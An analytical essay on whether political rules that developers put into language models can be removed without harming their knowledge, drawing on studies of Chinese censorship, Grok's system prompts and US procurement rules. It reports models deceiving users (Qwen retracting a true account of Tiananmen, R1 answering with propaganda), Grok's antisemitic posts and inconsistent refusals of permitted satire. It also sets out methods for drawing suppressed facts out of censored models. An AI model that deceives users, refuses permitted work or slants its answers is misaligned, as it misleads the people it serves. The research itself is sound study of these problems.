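# Whether a developer's political and cultural rules can be separated from what an AI model knows and can do

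## Where a developer's values enter a model, and what it would mean to separate them

The company that builds a large language model decides much about how it answers, and some of those decisions are political, such as what the model outputs about a massacre, a disputed territory, a ruling party or the company's owner. *Developer policy* means the rules a developer applies to what its model may output and how, whether they come from law, company choice or conviction. *Imposed values* are the political or cultural preferences that enter a model through such rules rather than from its training text. The question of separability is whether someone can remove imposed values without changing the model's knowledge and skills.

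CTGT, an AI company in San Francisco, asked two models the same question about Uyghur detention camps in China. The first was DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight model (its developer publishes the trained numbers, or weights, so that anyone can run and change it). Its answer was that no evidence of such camps existed. CTGT had built the second model by distillation, which means training a "student" model on text that a "teacher" model generates. The teacher was the same DeepSeek model, but the student's answer was that the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

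Semafor, which reported the work, also described the wider test, which used 152 pairs of prompts, each matching a question about China with a similar one that did not mention it, and models from four American laboratories as judges. CTGT tried only one pairing of teacher and student, and it did not establish why the denial failed to carry over. It also sells distilled models, though none built on Chinese ones, so the finding suits its business. The contrast is still a good illustration because it has at least two explanations. Perhaps the student already had the facts from earlier training, or perhaps the denial was so shallow in the teacher that its outputs passed on very little of it. Telling these apart requires knowing where in a model such a denial could be located.

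A model can withhold information through a *refusal*, such as "I can't discuss that", or through *narrative steering*, in which it addresses the question but repeats an approved account or leaves out what contradicts it. A reader who knows nothing of the subject can easily miss narrative steering, and in at least one well-studied model it is more common than refusal. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) collected about 10,030 English prompts that DeepSeek's R1 model censored and that three American models did not flag as unsafe. R1 refused only 2.7 percent of them and answered the other 97.3 percent with a stock statement favourable to China. For example, it answered a question about the history of Taiwan's independence movement with a paragraph on Taiwan as an inalienable part of China since ancient times.

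### Four places where values enter

Developers build a model in stages, and the first is *pretraining*. The developer gathers a huge amount of text and adjusts the model's weights until it predicts that text well. Most of the model's knowledge, including most of its command of languages and programming, comes from this stage, so the choice of text is already a choice about values. China regulates this choice in a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated it as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026). The standard requires a provider to sample every source before collecting from it, and to drop the source if more than 5 percent of its content is "illegal and unhealthy". That category begins with violations of socialist core values, including harm to the national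 image. The provider must then filter the remaining text. A provider that uses foreign text must combine it with domestic text in a reasonable proportion.

Pretraining choices are the hardest to undo, because an omission leaves nothing inside the model to delete. Someone has to supply the missing text, either by training the model further or by giving it documents along with the question. But omission is hard to do thoroughly. The Chinese standard's reference test passes a body of training text if 96 percent of a manual sample is clean, and 4 percent of a collection of trillions of words is still a lot of text. A developer could therefore follow the standard and still train a model on text that repeats the forbidden facts many times. CSET's editors also question how far the stricter measures can be enforced, given the pace of competition among Chinese developers.

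A freshly pretrained model will continue almost any text in almost any voice. *Post-training* turns it into a model that answers questions. The developer first trains it on chosen examples of good answers. People or other models then compare candidate answers, and further training makes the preferred kind more probable. Post-training changes the same weights as pretraining but uses far less data, and it mostly shapes how the model answers. At this stage, a developer can also teach the model to refuse questions or give approved accounts.

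The Chinese standard recommends a bank of at least 500 questions that a model must refuse and another of at least 500 that it must not refuse. The second bank has to cover China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs", so a provider cannot satisfy the standard by making its model refuse everything. The model must also give acceptable answers. The standard further requires that at least 90 percent of sampled output, taken directly from the model before any other processing, be free of the listed risks. A provider therefore cannot rely entirely on a filter added afterwards and has to build some of the policy into the model's weights.

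Undoing post-training requires access to the model's weights. Anyone who has them can train the model further on different answers or alter its internal activity while it runs, and either method costs a small fraction of what pretraining did. Someone who can reach the model only through a company's website can do neither, and can only reword the question. Even with full access, it is disputed how cleanly the developer's policy can be removed.

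The *system prompt* is a set of written instructions that the developer, or a business running the model, places before the user's message, usually out of the user's sight. These instructions do not change the model's weights, so the operator can undo one by deleting it. Lucas Hansen of CivAI, a nonprofit that explains AI's capabilities and dangers, told Fortune (2025) that changing the system prompt can alter a model's behaviour quickly without a full update.

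*Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) traces what happened in 2025 as Elon Musk's company xAI changed the instructions for Grok, its chatbot on the social network X. In February, users discovered an instruction to ignore sources claiming that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation; xAI blamed an employee and withdrew it. Over the July 4 holiday weekend, xAI added instructions to treat subjective viewpoints from the media as biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". On 8 July, Grok's account posted praise of Hitler. xAI took the bot offline, and its apology, quoted in The Post Millennial's *Grok apologizes for update that spawned antisemitic racist posts*, blamed an update that had run for 16 hours and was "independent of the underlying language model". That update had also exposed the bot to extremist posts by X users,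 so the new instructions may not have been the only cause. Both possible causes were outside the model's weights, and xAI could remove them within days.

The New York Times measured the subtler effect of these edits. It asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, under the successive prompts that xAI had used. In one example, reported in The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, Grok was asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Under its May prompt it gave no verdict, citing a lack of "neutral statistics", but under the July prompt it answered that the left was associated with more violent incidents. By 11 July more than half of the answers had moved to the right. About a third, mostly on social issues such as abortion, had moved to the left, according to the Times passage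 reproduced in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). A prompt is easy to change, but the effect depends on the model's weights, and xAI evidently could not steer every topic the way Musk wanted.

*Filters* are separate programs that leave the model itself unchanged. They inspect the user's message or the model's answer, and block or replace it if it contains a listed keyword or if a classifier (a small model that sorts text into categories) flags it. The Chinese standard recommends a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated at least weekly. An operator can switch a filter off immediately, and an outsider can avoid it by running the model on another machine if the weights are public.

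Running a model elsewhere is also the standard way to find out whether a filter was responsible. R1's political answers persisted when it ran on private machines, and Naseh and colleagues believe it was the first model for which anyone had shown this, since earlier reports concerned chatbots on the web. The test can show that the policy is in the weights, but not whether it came from pretraining or post-training, since both change the weights. The test will not always be so easy to run, because the Chinese standard requires models installed on a user's own device to have a security module that checks output against a keyword library and fetches new keywords whenever the device is online.

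### What Chinese and American rules require

The standard adds detail to a more general law, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which Chinese regulators issued in July 2023. Under Article 2, the measures apply to services that offer generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. They do not apply to companies and institutions that develop or use the technology but, in ETO's translation, "have not provided generative AI services to the (mainland) public". The law is therefore not obviously aimed at publishing weights for foreigners to download. But a company that serves the Chinese public and also publishes its weights would have to train two versions to keep the domestic policy out of the exported one, and Article 2 gives it no reason to do so.

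The first clause of Article 4 in the Chinese text, reprinted as *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2024), requires providers and users to uphold core socialist values. It also bans generating several kinds of content: incitement to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system, content that endangers national security or harms the national image, separatism, threats to national unity and social stability, terrorism, ethnic hatred, pornography, and false and harmful information. The second clause, on discrimination, lists the stages at which a provider must act: algorithm design, the selection of training data, the generation and optimisation of the model, and the running of the service. The first clause lists no stages, so it governs the model's output but leaves the method to the provider.

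Regulators still apply the measures, which remain "interim" after three years. On 13 May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China listed 72 new services registered under them, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026).

The American rules have a much narrower reach because they apply only to what the federal government buys. President Trump signed Executive Order 14319 on 23 July 2025. Its text, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), directs agencies to buy only models that meet two principles. *Truth-seeking* requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under *ideological neutrality*, developers "shall not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments"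 into a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. A vendor can satisfy the neutrality principle through disclosure, for instance of its system prompt.

The order is not neutral about what counts as ideology. The only dogma it names is "diversity, equity, and inclusion", in which it includes the "incorporation of concepts like" unconscious bias and systemic racism. A vendor whose model treats unconscious bias as an ordinary topic of psychological research has to guess whether that counts as dogma. Article 4 puts a heavier burden on Chinese companies, which must avoid a long list of forbidden conclusions and register with a regulator. But the order still expresses a government's view of contested questions, and a developer that wants federal contracts has a reason to train its model to match that view.

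*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) turned the order into instructions for agencies. In this memorandum of 11 December 2025, Russell Vought, the director of the Office of Management and Budget, requires compliance terms in every new contract for a language model and gives agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures. At a minimum, an agency must ask the vendor for its acceptable-use policy, summary documentation about the model, user guides and a channel for complaints. For agencies that want more information, the memorandum suggests questions about all four entry points: pretraining, post-training, system prompts and content filters. It also suggests asking about any changes the developer made to comply with another government's regulations, which would be especially relevant for a Chinese model. However, the memorandum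 recommends only "due diligence" for models that agencies acquire under a free open-source licence, and many Chinese models are available that way.

According to a critique in Lawfare, the memorandum lets vendors assess their own performance and is too lenient on existing contracts. It lapses after two years unless the budget office renews it. In May 2026, the Department of Energy (2026) instructed its contracting officers in how to apply it. The Federal Trade Commission has proposed that undisclosed steering by companies that advertise objectivity may count as deception, according to a summary by the law firm Merits & Tree (2026). That proposal would extend the idea beyond procurement.

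### Four meanings of "separable"

Both governments' rules are based on the assumption that a developer can adjust a model's political answers and still have a useful model. It is less clear whether an outsider can reverse the adjustment, partly because "separable" can mean at least four things.

1. *The facts are retained.* The model still holds the suppressed information, and some way of questioning it, or of reading its internal activity, brings the information out without first supplying it.
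2. *The policy is distinct.* Something identifiable inside the model carries the policy and not much else. The usual candidate is a *direction*: a line in the space of the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text) along which some feature, such as political sensitivity, varies.
3. *The removal is clean.* Someone can stop the policy from shaping answers while knowledge, skill and unrelated behaviour stay as they were. The opposite case, in which these change along with the imposed values, is *entanglement*.
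4. *The remainder is neutral.* Once the policy has gone, the model's account of contested matters favours no side.

People slide between these constantly. Someone coaxes a censored model into describing the Tiananmen massacre, and concludes that the censorship is a thin coat of paint over an honest machine. That is evidence of retained facts and of nothing else on the list. (CTGT's student model is not even that, so far as DeepSeek is concerned, because its answer about the camps may owe nothing to what DeepSeek's model knows.)

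A model could retain the facts without having a distinct political policy. Training on approved answers might slightly change how it handles thousands of topics, with no single component responsible and so none to remove. The right question would still draw out the facts. Another possibility is that the political policy uses the same mechanism as ordinary safety refusals. Naseh and colleagues found a related problem in an existing set of 1,156 prompts on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. OpenAI's o3-mini-high also censored about 83 percent of them, because so many were requests for something harmful that merely had a Chinese setting. A researcher who used those prompts to look for the direction of Chinese censorship might well find the direction for refusing to help with violence.

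A distinct policy does not guarantee a clean removal either. The model may also use the component that registers political sensitivity for other tasks, such as flagging that historians disagree, and removing it may make the model worse at them. The training that installed the policy may also have changed other behavior. The security company CrowdStrike reported that R1 wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned Tibet or the Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspects that the report picked out its most striking cases. If the effect is real, removing the direction behind R1's political answers would not necessarily make its code more secure.

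Grok is the best example of how a developer's rules can be removed cleanly without leaving a neutral model. Deleting a system prompt is the cleanest kind of removal because it doesn't change the model's weights or the knowledge in them. xAI sells businesses a version of Grok without the editorial instructions, and its answers to the Times's questions were much more neutral, "similar to ChatGPT or Gemini". But those are also American chatbots whose developers have policies of their own, so resembling them doesn't make Grok neutral. A slant can also arise without a written instruction. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* describes how Grok 4, released in July 2025, searched for Musk's opinions before answering contentious questions, although nothing in its prompt told it to, so there was no instruction to delete. According to the programmer Simon Willison,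 the likeliest explanation is that the model had learned that xAI built it and that Musk owns xAI.

The four meanings do not each require the one before. A developer might retrain a model until it stops giving the approved answers and still does as well on every test of skill, without ever learning where in the model the policy was. The removal would be clean, but it wouldn't show that the policy had been distinct from the rest of the model. The reverse combination is more worrying for a user. Suppose the pretraining text contained nothing about an event, and post-training then added a refusal with its own distinct direction. Someone could easily remove the refusal, but the model would then answer questions about the event fluently by guessing.

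## Telling a developer's policy apart from the slant of the training text

Suppose a model describes China's one-party system in flattering terms and someone wants to stop it from doing so. If the model picked up the flattery from millions of web pages during pretraining, undoing the developer's policy won't remove it. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that developers cannot easily remove the effect of particular training text without making the model worse. So before anyone tries to remove a slant, it helps to know whether the developer's policy produced it.

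China is a difficult case because the same government influences both developers' policies and the training text. Its regulators set rules for what models may output, while the Communist Party's Publicity Department scripts newspaper articles that spread across the web and into that text. The rules and the articles push a model towards the same answers, so a single answer praising the Party could come from either. Researchers therefore compare many answers while changing one thing at a time. Four such comparisons are useful here, but all can mislead.

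| Comparison | What a difference suggests | Why it might mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The same question in two languages | The model learned a slant from text in one of the languages | The developer may have taught its policy mainly in that language, or the model may guess the user's country from it |
| Sensitive topics against neutral ones | The cause is specific to politics, and the model is not simply weak in general | State censorship also thins out the training text on the sensitive topics |
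| Models from different countries | The developer or its country makes a difference | Law, training text, budget and the developer's own preferences all change at once |
| The same model, told that it is running in different countries | The model adjusts its answers to a presumed audience | The model could have learned to adjust from text or from post-training |

### How far text alone can slant a model

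Waight and colleagues ran an experiment that involved no developer policy. They took Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta whose training data contained little Chinese, and continued its pretraining on Chinese documents. One version was trained on government-scripted newspaper articles, another on different state-controlled news from the same dates and on the same topics, and a third on ordinary Chinese web pages. All three then went through the same standard post-training in English, so nobody taught them to defend the Chinese government.

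After the model was trained on only 6,400 scripted articles, its Chinese-language answers about Chinese politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time. The scripted articles had a stronger effect than the other state-controlled news. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered that it was, but the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China was a democratic country.

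The experiment used a high concentration of this material on a small, old model, and the researchers admit that they don't know how closely this resembles commercial training. They also measured how much of the material is in CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training language models. About 3.1 million of its Chinese documents, or 1.64 percent, shared long passages with scripted articles or with articles from an app that teaches Xi Jinping's thought. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3 to 24 percent. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked those sites would still collect most of the material.

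Commercial developers don't publish their training text, but researchers can recover some of it from the models. Waight and colleagues gave several OpenAI and Anthropic models the first ten words of distinctive phrases from state media. The models correctly completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the Chinese web.

The researchers then put the same political questions to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 in Chinese and in English, translated the answers into one language and asked nine research assistants which answer in each pair was more favorable to the Chinese government. The assistants picked the answer to the Chinese-language question 75.3 percent of the time. On questions unrelated to China, they picked it about half the time, as expected by chance. When a language model judged the answers, the gap was wider for bigger models, at 88.2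 percent for Claude Opus and 68.8 percent for the smaller Claude Sonnet. Questions from real users produced the same pattern.

OpenAI and Anthropic have no obvious reason to train their models to favour Beijing, let alone only in Chinese, so the training text is the more natural explanation. That text needn't all be propaganda, since people writing in Chinese may on average be kinder to China anyway. To see whether the pattern held elsewhere, Waight and colleagues studied 37 countries, each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of its main language. Where the press was less free, the models' answers tended to be more favourable to the government in the local language than in English. In the countries with the freest press, the answers differed little or leaned slightly the other way. This is a correlation, and the researchers concede that each of their studies, taken alone, has other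 possible explanations. I think the argument depends most on the Llama experiment, because the researchers controlled the training text themselves.

A developer could close the language gap, for instance by having the system translate every question into English before answering. Waight and colleagues point out that this would remove only a visible symptom of the slant. A model that gives the same answer in every language may therefore still be influenced by state media.

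### Why text does not explain the refusals of Chinese models

If Chinese-language text were the main cause of censored answers, asking in English should make them much less common. Pan and Xu tested this in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (PNAS Nexus, February 2026), using 145 questions about Chinese politics. They drew the questions from events that Chinese censors had removed from social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually. They asked four Chinese and five American models each question, in most cases repeating it in 100 separate conversations.

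In Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 percent of the questions, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. None of the American models refused more than 2.8 percent. All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, as one would expect if the training text affected refusals. But the gap between the two languages within each model was much smaller than the gap between the Chinese and American models, so whatever made the Chinese models refuse mostly applied in English too.

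*Controlling information in the age of AI*, which covers over 100 prompts to three Chinese chatbots, reports an even smaller language effect. Answers in English, French and Japanese were almost identical to those in Mandarin. The chatbots were finished products, though, so filters outside the model may have contributed to the similarity.

Pan and Xu also picked out 30 less sensitive questions, on subjects that the Chinese search engine Baidu covers openly. The Chinese and American models differed much less on these. This smaller gap counts against the idea that the Chinese models were just less capable, or that their makers had built them for customers with different tastes. It is weaker evidence against the training text as the cause, because censors have spent decades deleting Chinese writing about protests and dissidents while leaving the less sensitive subjects alone. A model trained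 on what remained would also do worse on the sensitive questions.

The way a model fails helps distinguish policy from gaps in the training text. A model that lacks the facts should get things wrong or admit that it doesn't know, whereas developers usually teach stock apologies in post-training. Pan and Xu's data blurs this distinction somewhat, because their list of refusal phrases includes "I do not know". Their figures for inaccuracy are still consistent with the refusals being taught. Between 8 and 22 percent of the Chinese models' answers were completely inaccurate, against 6 to 10 percent for the American ones, so the two ranges overlap while the refusal rates do not. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. Pan and Xu count such answers as a sign of censorship, but they accept that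 a model with little text on a subject may also invent things.

ChatGLM, which refused least, was based on a version released before China's Interim Measures took effect in August 2023, which is a further hint that regulation contributed to the refusals. But ChatGLM also came out of academic research, which may be the real reason it refused less, and one model is weak evidence. Pan and Xu say their study is observational and does not prove that regulation caused the refusals. The study is also old for this field, since they wrote the questions in June 2023 and seven of the nine models date from that year.

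Aleph Alpha, a German AI company, published a more recent test on 28 September 2026. Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), a Czech news article, describes the results. Aleph Alpha put 967 questions on subjects sensitive in China to six models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, and its grading system rated 17 to 41 percent of the answers as balanced. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused about two-thirds of the questions. For comparison, the French model Mistral Small gave balanced answers 92 percent of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 70 percent. Claude fell well short of "balanced" without any Chinese policy, so it would be wrong to attribute the Chinese models' whole shortfall to regulation. Aleph Alpha sells "sovereign" AI to governments and companies, and benefits if customers distrust its Chinese competitors.

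The Chinese models were mostly balanced on general questions unrelated to China, which again suggests that the slant is specific to the sensitive topics. But it can spill over into other answers. When Aleph Alpha asked Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 about censorship in the United States, the model began with a fairly balanced description and ended by defending China's management of the internet. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, from the Central European research institute CEIAS, documents similar spillover. A researcher who used questions like the one about American censorship as the neutral baseline would underestimate the slant.

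### Language as a clue to the audience

Policy has become harder to tell apart from the slant of the training text since Pan and Xu collected their data, because most recent Chinese models rarely refuse. Vals AI, a company that benchmarks AI models, reported this on 12 October 2026 in *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026). The company put hundreds of politically sensitive questions to Chinese, American and other models in five language versions, and scored each answer from least to most "pro-China". DeepSeek's latest model still refused often, but the other recent Chinese models tended to answer and, in many cases, to endorse the official position. A refusal is fairly good evidence of policy, whereas an endorsement could come from policy or from the training text.

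The Chinese models also differed from one another. GLM-5.3 Flash answered yes when asked in English whether China violates human rights, and added that the United Nations, journalists and several governments had documented the violations extensively. Regulation has evidently not forced every Chinese developer to put the same answers into its models' weights.

Most of the models, including American ones, were more favourable to China in Simplified Chinese than in English, Russian or Spanish, which agrees with Waight and colleagues. However, the difference between languages was much larger in the Chinese models. The training text alone may produce a gap roughly the size of the American models' gap, and the extra gap in the Chinese models may come from policy taught mainly in Chinese. A developer could also teach refusals mainly in Chinese, so that a model answers a question in English but refuses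 it in Chinese. But Chinese developers probably also use more Chinese text, which could widen the gap in favourability without any policy.

Ozerov considered another explanation, that the model might use the language of the question to guess where the user is and answer accordingly. To test this, Vals AI added a system prompt stating that the model was running inside a company in a particular country. Some models gave answers more favourable to China when the company was in mainland China than when it was in the United States. The weights and the language of the question were the same in both cases, so the stated location alone changed the answers.

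Comparing answers across languages is a weaker test of training text because a question in Chinese may lead a model either to draw on Chinese sources or to answer as if for a reader in China, and the results would look the same. Vals AI also found slightly more favourable answers in Simplified Chinese, the script of the mainland, than in the Traditional Chinese of Taiwan and Hong Kong. Either explanation fits that small difference, because changing the script changes both the likely audience and the likely sources.

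Vals AI scored answers from "a Western liberal-democratic perspective", counting them as pro-China if they agreed with official narratives, sided with government authority or described the government positively. A true statement that suits Beijing could therefore raise a model's pro-China score. Forcing models to answer yes or no changed some results substantially, and the models reasoned more often about which answer was expected. Running Chinese models inside software for coding agents typically reduced their refusals and their pro-China lean.

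### American models: policy, text or caution?

Chinese policy may reach American models indirectly. Aleph Alpha found the Party line in 17 percent of the answers from Nemotron Cascade 2, a model from the American chipmaker Nvidia. According to Jarvis AI, Aleph Alpha attributes this to about 3,500 examples in the model's later training that came from DeepSeek and Qwen models. These made up fewer than one in 2,500 of the 9.3 million examples, and only an experiment without them could show that they were responsible. If they were, Nvidia's model picked up another developer's policy from its training text, and a customer who asked Nvidia about its political rules would not find this out. Vals AI found a subtler case in OpenAI's most recent image model, which inserted official Chinese terminology implying that Taiwan is part of China.

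Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. Each model then rated, in a new conversation, how favourable its own descriptions were. American models prompted in English described Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more favourably than Chinese models prompted in Chinese did. The Chinese models described Soviet, North Korean and Chinese leaders more favourably. This comparison changes the language, the developer and the country at once, so it can't separate a developer's policy from the slant of the training text. American developers also differ among themselves.

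The differences among the American models are more informative because these models were prompted in the same language and built under the same national law. They still differed in how they judged figures associated with progressive values. The developers' choices are a likely reason, but those include the choice of training text. The paper's title overstates the finding, because Buyl and colleagues compared the models' judgements and did not measure their creators' beliefs.

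The broadest test of whether American models defer to foreign governments is *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) by the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions. In March 2026, the Board used English prompts to ask ten models from six companies, including Meta, for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five actively punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey), and five do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). The models refused 34 percent of requests about the first group and 14 percent about the second.

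The Board sent its requests from Australia and switched off the cloud providers' optional filters, so the refusals probably came from the models themselves. Some refusals cited foreign law, as when Google's Gemini 3 Pro declined to make a flyer against the King of Thailand because of Thailand's laws against insulting the monarchy. Others cited rules that the model applied inconsistently. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping, saying it could not criticise "any other political leader", yet it produced all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. The Board warns that a model's stated reasons do not reliably explain why it refused.

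The pattern of refusals is better evidence than the stated reasons. Gemini 3 Pro refused 30 percent of the requests about restrictive countries and 1 percent of the others, while Gemini 3 Flash, from the same company, refused none. A company-wide rule protecting foreign rulers should have affected both models, and so should the training text if, as seems likely, they learned from similar material. The difference more likely arose in post-training, perhaps by accident.

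Taiwan does not punish people for criticising the government, yet Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5 percent of the requests about Taiwan, against 7.5 percent for the other four permissive places. (The Board's table contradicts its text for several Google, DeepSeek and OpenAI models, but the Anthropic figures are consistent.) A rule of obeying local law would not produce the higher rate for Taiwan. More likely, the training text associates Taiwan with danger and dispute, and post-training had made the model cautious about such topics.

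The same combination could explain many of the other refusals. Most models refused to write flyers more often than limericks, and a flyer is the one that could get someone arrested. The Board also asked models whether there were good reasons to join a protest. When they answered that there were none, they mentioned "risk" in their reasoning in 57 percent of cases for restrictive countries and 12 percent for permissive ones. Protesting in Saudi Arabia is dangerous, and a model can learn that from accurate reporting. It may then apply a general rule about avoiding harm even when the user is in Brisbane and in no danger.

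Other results look much more like deliberate policy. When the Board asked for political opinions, the models refused 41 percent of the time for both groups of countries, and the rate depended mainly on the model. Anthropic says publicly that it trains Claude to be even-handed, and its models often declined to judge any government. DeepSeek's models almost never declined, and DeepSeek-V3 gave a favourable answer about China's leaders and institutions in all 60 of its usable responses. DeepSeek-R1 did so 84 percent of the time for China but only 2 percent for Turkey, so it was not simply deferring to authoritarian governments. Vals AI found that the yes-or-no format used for these questions can change results, but the format alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

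The Board thinks weak associations in the training text may explain some of the differences, but that later training more probably explains the consistent behaviour. It does not claim to know the cause, and Suzor, writing as a Board member in *An Export We Don't Want*, says "we don't know exactly why this is happening". If the training text and the model's general caution together produce the American refusals, there may be no rule about Thailand or Taiwan to remove. A developer could make the model less cautious about protests in general, but that would also change its answers to people planning violent protests.

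## Whether the suppressed facts are still in the model

When a developer's policy keeps facts out of a model's answers, removing the policy helps only if the model has those facts. News reports often blur the distinction between withholding facts and lacking them. According to the summary line of CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find*, published on 2 October 2026, Alibaba's Qwen has "no memory of Tiananmen Square". The article itself makes the weaker claim that a model "programmed for censorship" doesn't acknowledge the violent suppression of the 2019 protests in Hong Kong. A model can fail to acknowledge an event and still contain a detailed account of it, so the article is evidence of suppression but doesn't show that the model lacks the facts.

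Jonathan Hall, who reviews Britain's laws on state threats, questioned Qwen 3 and wrote about it in the Daily Telegraph. According to Rediff's summary of his article, *'Nothing Happened At Tiananmen Square In June 1989'*, the model mentioned a military deployment at Tiananmen. When Hall pressed it on this, it answered "I now retract" and denied that any deployment had taken place.

Researchers can show that a model has retained a fact by asking about it in different ways until the model gives a true answer. They can also ask the model whether its own false answer is true, or read the reasoning that some models write before answering, which may contain what the answer omits.

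### Getting true answers from censored models

The most thorough evidence comes from Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*. They wanted to test methods of getting the truth out of dishonest models. Earlier researchers had trained models to keep a secret and then tried to extract it, but a secret planted for an experiment may be unusually easy to find. Casademunt and colleagues instead used Chinese open-weight models, which were already censored.

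OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote 80 questions on each of 12 topics, including Falun Gong, the Great Leap Forward and Covid. Qwen3-32B answered each of the 960 questions five times, and another OpenAI model scored the answers for accuracy. The researchers kept the 100 questions with the lowest average scores, using ten to tune their methods and 90 for the test.

The researchers also needed a list of facts that a good answer should contain. GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, answered each question 20 times, and GPT-5.2 split its answers into single claims. The researchers merged duplicates, dropped any claim that appeared fewer than three times and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash check the rest. This left more than 1,500 reference facts. For a question about why Liu Xiaobo was detained in 2008, the list includes his part in drafting Charter 08, a manifesto for democratic freedoms, and the fact that Czechoslovakia's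 Charter 77 inspired it.

Each model then answered every test question ten times. Gemini scored each answer's honesty from 0 to 100, based on accuracy and completeness, and checked the answer against the reference facts. Under ordinary questioning, Qwen3-32B scored 42.8. It refused only 6.4 percent of the time, but 36.6 percent of its answers contradicted at least one fact.

Some of the techniques for getting better answers changed only the input. In one, the researchers put unrelated questions with truthful answers ahead of the sensitive question. In another, they gave the model text to continue instead of a chat message. Other techniques changed the model itself, for instance by training it on examples of honesty about unrelated subjects. The table shows the results of putting unrelated questions and truthful answers first.

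| Model | Honesty score | Reference facts mentioned per answer | Answers contradicting a reference fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 42.8 → 66.1 | 44.9% → 72.3% | 36.6% → 20.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 17.2 → 25.8 | 14.1% → 33.7% | 45.4% → 48.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 15.3 → 76.9 | 14.8% → 74.4% | 37.6% → 13.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 26.9 → 74.6 | 24.5% → 61.8% | 43.9% → 17.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 27.1 → 50.5 | 25.4% → 45.2% | 43.8% → 31.0% |
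| GPT-4.1 mini, for comparison | 94.0 | 82.0% | 3.9% |

The change in DeepSeek's R1 was especially large. Over ten ordinary answers to each question, it got 26 percent of the reference facts right more often than wrong. With the unrelated answers placed first, that share rose to 92 percent, close to the 98 percent that GPT-4.1 mini achieved on facts drawn from its own answers. The small Qwen model responded best to honesty training, which raised the same measure from 26 to 73 percent. Instructing a model to be honest did much less. It added about ten points to Qwen3-32B's honesty score and doubled the small model's refusals.

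None of these techniques supplied any information about the sensitive topics, so the facts must have come from the censored models themselves. Western models wrote some of the training examples and could have passed on some of their own knowledge through them, but the training generally worked better when the censored models wrote the examples instead.

Much of the improvement probably came from disrupting the policy rather than from encouraging honesty. Placing random chat before the question also raised the scores, and so did training on ordinary instructions and answers unrelated to honesty. When the researchers kept the same instructions but used answers written by DeepSeek, the model became less honest.

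No technique eliminated false answers. R1 came closest when the researchers gave it text to continue, with 5.6 percent of its answers contradicting a reference fact. That rate is hard to distinguish from GPT-4.1 mini's 3.9 percent. On Qwen3-32B, 16.9 percent of answers were still false with the best technique, too many for grading errors to explain. Those false answers could come from what remains of the policy, false accounts in the pretraining text or gaps in what the model learned. The same uncertainty applies to the small Qwen model's poor scores, which Casademunt and colleagues attribute to either stronger censorship or weaker general ability.

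### What the choice of questions and facts leaves open

The reference facts come from American models. A claim counted only if GPT-4.1 mini repeated it and Gemini accepted it, so the test reflects both models' omissions and mistakes. Many of the facts are names and dates that anyone can check. But one is that the lack of a transparent investigation after a police operation at a Hong Kong metro station "further entrenched public suspicion". That is closer to a judgement, and a model would lose marks for disputing it.

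This is a serious problem for judging whether the recovered answers are neutral. It casts less doubt on whether the models have the information, because a model that knew nothing about Charter 08 would be very unlikely to guess that a Czechoslovak document had inspired it.

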